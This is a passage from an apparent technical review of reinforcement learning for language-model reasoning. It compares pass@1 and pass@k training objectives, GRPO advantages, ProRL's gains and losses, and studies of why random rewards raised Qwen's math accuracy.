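pass@1 = ½ Brier score + ½ Σ q(a)²

The last term is half the chance that two sampled answers agree, so it grows when answers become more alike, whether they are right or wrong.

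This matters when the policy cannot tell some problems apart. Suppose the correct answer is A for 70% of such problems and B for the rest. Always answering A gives the highest pass@1, 70%, but never solves the other 30%, however many attempts the policy gets. Answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gives the best average Brier score. This mix lowers pass@1 to 58% but raises pass@16 to 99.9%.

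The advantage formula alone does not show that GRPO reinforces wrong answers. If the right result has a probability of 15% and the most common wrong one has 50%, then without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the right result's average advantage is +0.85 and the wrong one's is −0.15, so training on that problem still favours the right result. The conflict arises when the model has to use one answer for several problems. PPO with a verifier also maximises pass@1, so Fan's argument applies to it too.

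Fan proposes subtracting from each reward the share of the group's other answers that give the same result. The most common wrong answer therefore gets the largest penalty among wrong answers, and a group with only wrong answers now provides a training signal if some results recur more often than others. The penalty stays at full strength for the first 80% of training and then fades, so that training ends by optimising ordinary pass@1.

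Fan tested this only in simulations with five possible answers per problem. In one, the policy learned to tell problems apart more slowly than it learned to favour common answers. The new method reached a pass@16 of 95.8%, compared with 86.6% for GRPO, and was slightly more accurate at low temperature. Fan leaves open whether large models learn these two things at such different speeds.

### Rewarding groups for at least one right answer

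Another approach makes pass@k the training objective. *Pass@k Training*, a 2025 method, considers every possible set of k answers from a group and gives a set a reward of 1 if it contains at least one right answer. Each answer's advantage depends on the average reward of the sets it belongs to. From the formulas in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the advantages for groups of eight and k = 4 are:

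| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4, right | Pass@4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

With six right answers, every set of four contains at least one right answer, so more right answers cannot raise the group's score. Problems that the policy already solves often therefore have little effect on training.

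If p is the success rate on a problem, the gradient of pass@k is

∇[1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

For each problem, the gradient of pass@k points in the same direction as the gradient of ordinary accuracy, but it gives hard problems more weight. With k = 4, a problem with a 5% success rate counts about seven times as much as one with a 50% rate. Unlike the reward for unlikely proofs, the pass@k objective doesn't favour a rare correct method over a common one for the same problem.

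Training on pass@k with k above 1 preserves rare answers when the policy can't tell problems apart. In one of Fan's examples, three answers are right for 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the problems. Training on pass@1 would make the policy always give the first answer. With pass@4, it would give the three answers about 51%, 33% and 16% of the time, which is slightly more even than the shares of problems for which they are right.

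### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) points out that on questions with four options, random guesses give a pass@16 of about 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would get 64% of the problems right at least once.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. By ordinary pass@k, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model caught up with its DAPO-trained version. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was less clear on easier problems, and the trained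 model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a verifier that checks only the final answer can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%, responses with sound reasoning get higher advantages on average. This works only if sound reasoning succeeds more often, and it works slowly. In their repeat of DAPO's training, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but many of the correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

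Guessing does not explain all of the base models' advantage. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The same reversal at large k appeared on programming problems, where an answer must pass a set of tests, and in He and colleagues' Lean proofs. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary pass@k overstates the base models' ability on AIME in particular.

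### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Nvidia's 2025 ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer and on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, the Nvidia team suggested that earlier runs had used too narrow a range of tasks and ended before the policy could explore. The team reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

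ProRL kept GRPO's group comparison and added separate clipping limits, dynamic sampling and a KL penalty with a reference model that it replaced at intervals. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of ProRL's developers, examined which questions the ProRL model gained and lost. With at least 1,024 attempts per question, the second version of the model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Rare successes can appear or disappear by chance, but chance alone would not produce so many more losses than gains.

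The result varied by task:

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL's first version stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. The second version gained 39 questions outside mathematics and 9 in mathematics.

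ProRL also shows that a model can vary its wording more while its answers become less varied. The entropy of individual tokens rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Methods that preserve token entropy, such as DAPO's higher clipping limit, may therefore fail to preserve different solutions.

Other studies suggest that new solutions are more likely on unfamiliar tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training improved pass@k on Zebra puzzles, which are logic problems less common in pretraining data than mathematics or code. Its 32-billion-parameter model also had a higher pass@k than its base model on AIME at every k tested, but pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings, according to the study.

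*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this in a controlled setting. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. This could reconcile the gains on puzzles with the results of Yue and colleagues, who tested models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well.

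A model trained on another model's solutions is not limited to learning from its own samples. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with DAPO, using the same starting model and dataset. On Minerva, the DAPO model was more accurate with one attempt per problem, at 40.8% compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the problems, the starting model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

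### Gains from random rewards

Accuracy can rise even when the policy learns nothing from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

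Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to write solutions as computer code without running it. Qwen's answers with code are right more often than those without, and training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

They attribute the change to clipping. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so the updates should cancel on average. Clipping upsets this balance when training takes several steps on the same answers. The upper limit doesn't restrict very common tokens, as in the DAPO example, but the lower limit still restricts how far their probability can fall. With ε = 0.2, it stops a token with a probability of 90% from being pushed below 72%. Common behaviors therefore tend to become more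 common.

Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. They argue that random rewards harm an accurate model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH problem and tried to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers.

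The measured gain from training also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu listed *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported starting scores differed from official or standardised results. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the *Spurious Rewards* team found that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen's MATH score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training. Some of the gain from random rewards may therefore reflect ability that the model already had but the default prompt failed to bring out.

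Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. It tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in training. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Versions saved after the model began training on a more selective mix of text also made large gains in some random-reward runs.

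Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version of a model on identical answers with identical random rewards, to separate the effect of the model from that of its answers. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a different set of answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. In one run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the averages are a better measure of the effect of random rewards.

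In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random tokens contained no mathematics to learn, so the instruction probably brought out behavior the model had already learned. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing training methods on several model families and including random-reward runs as controls.
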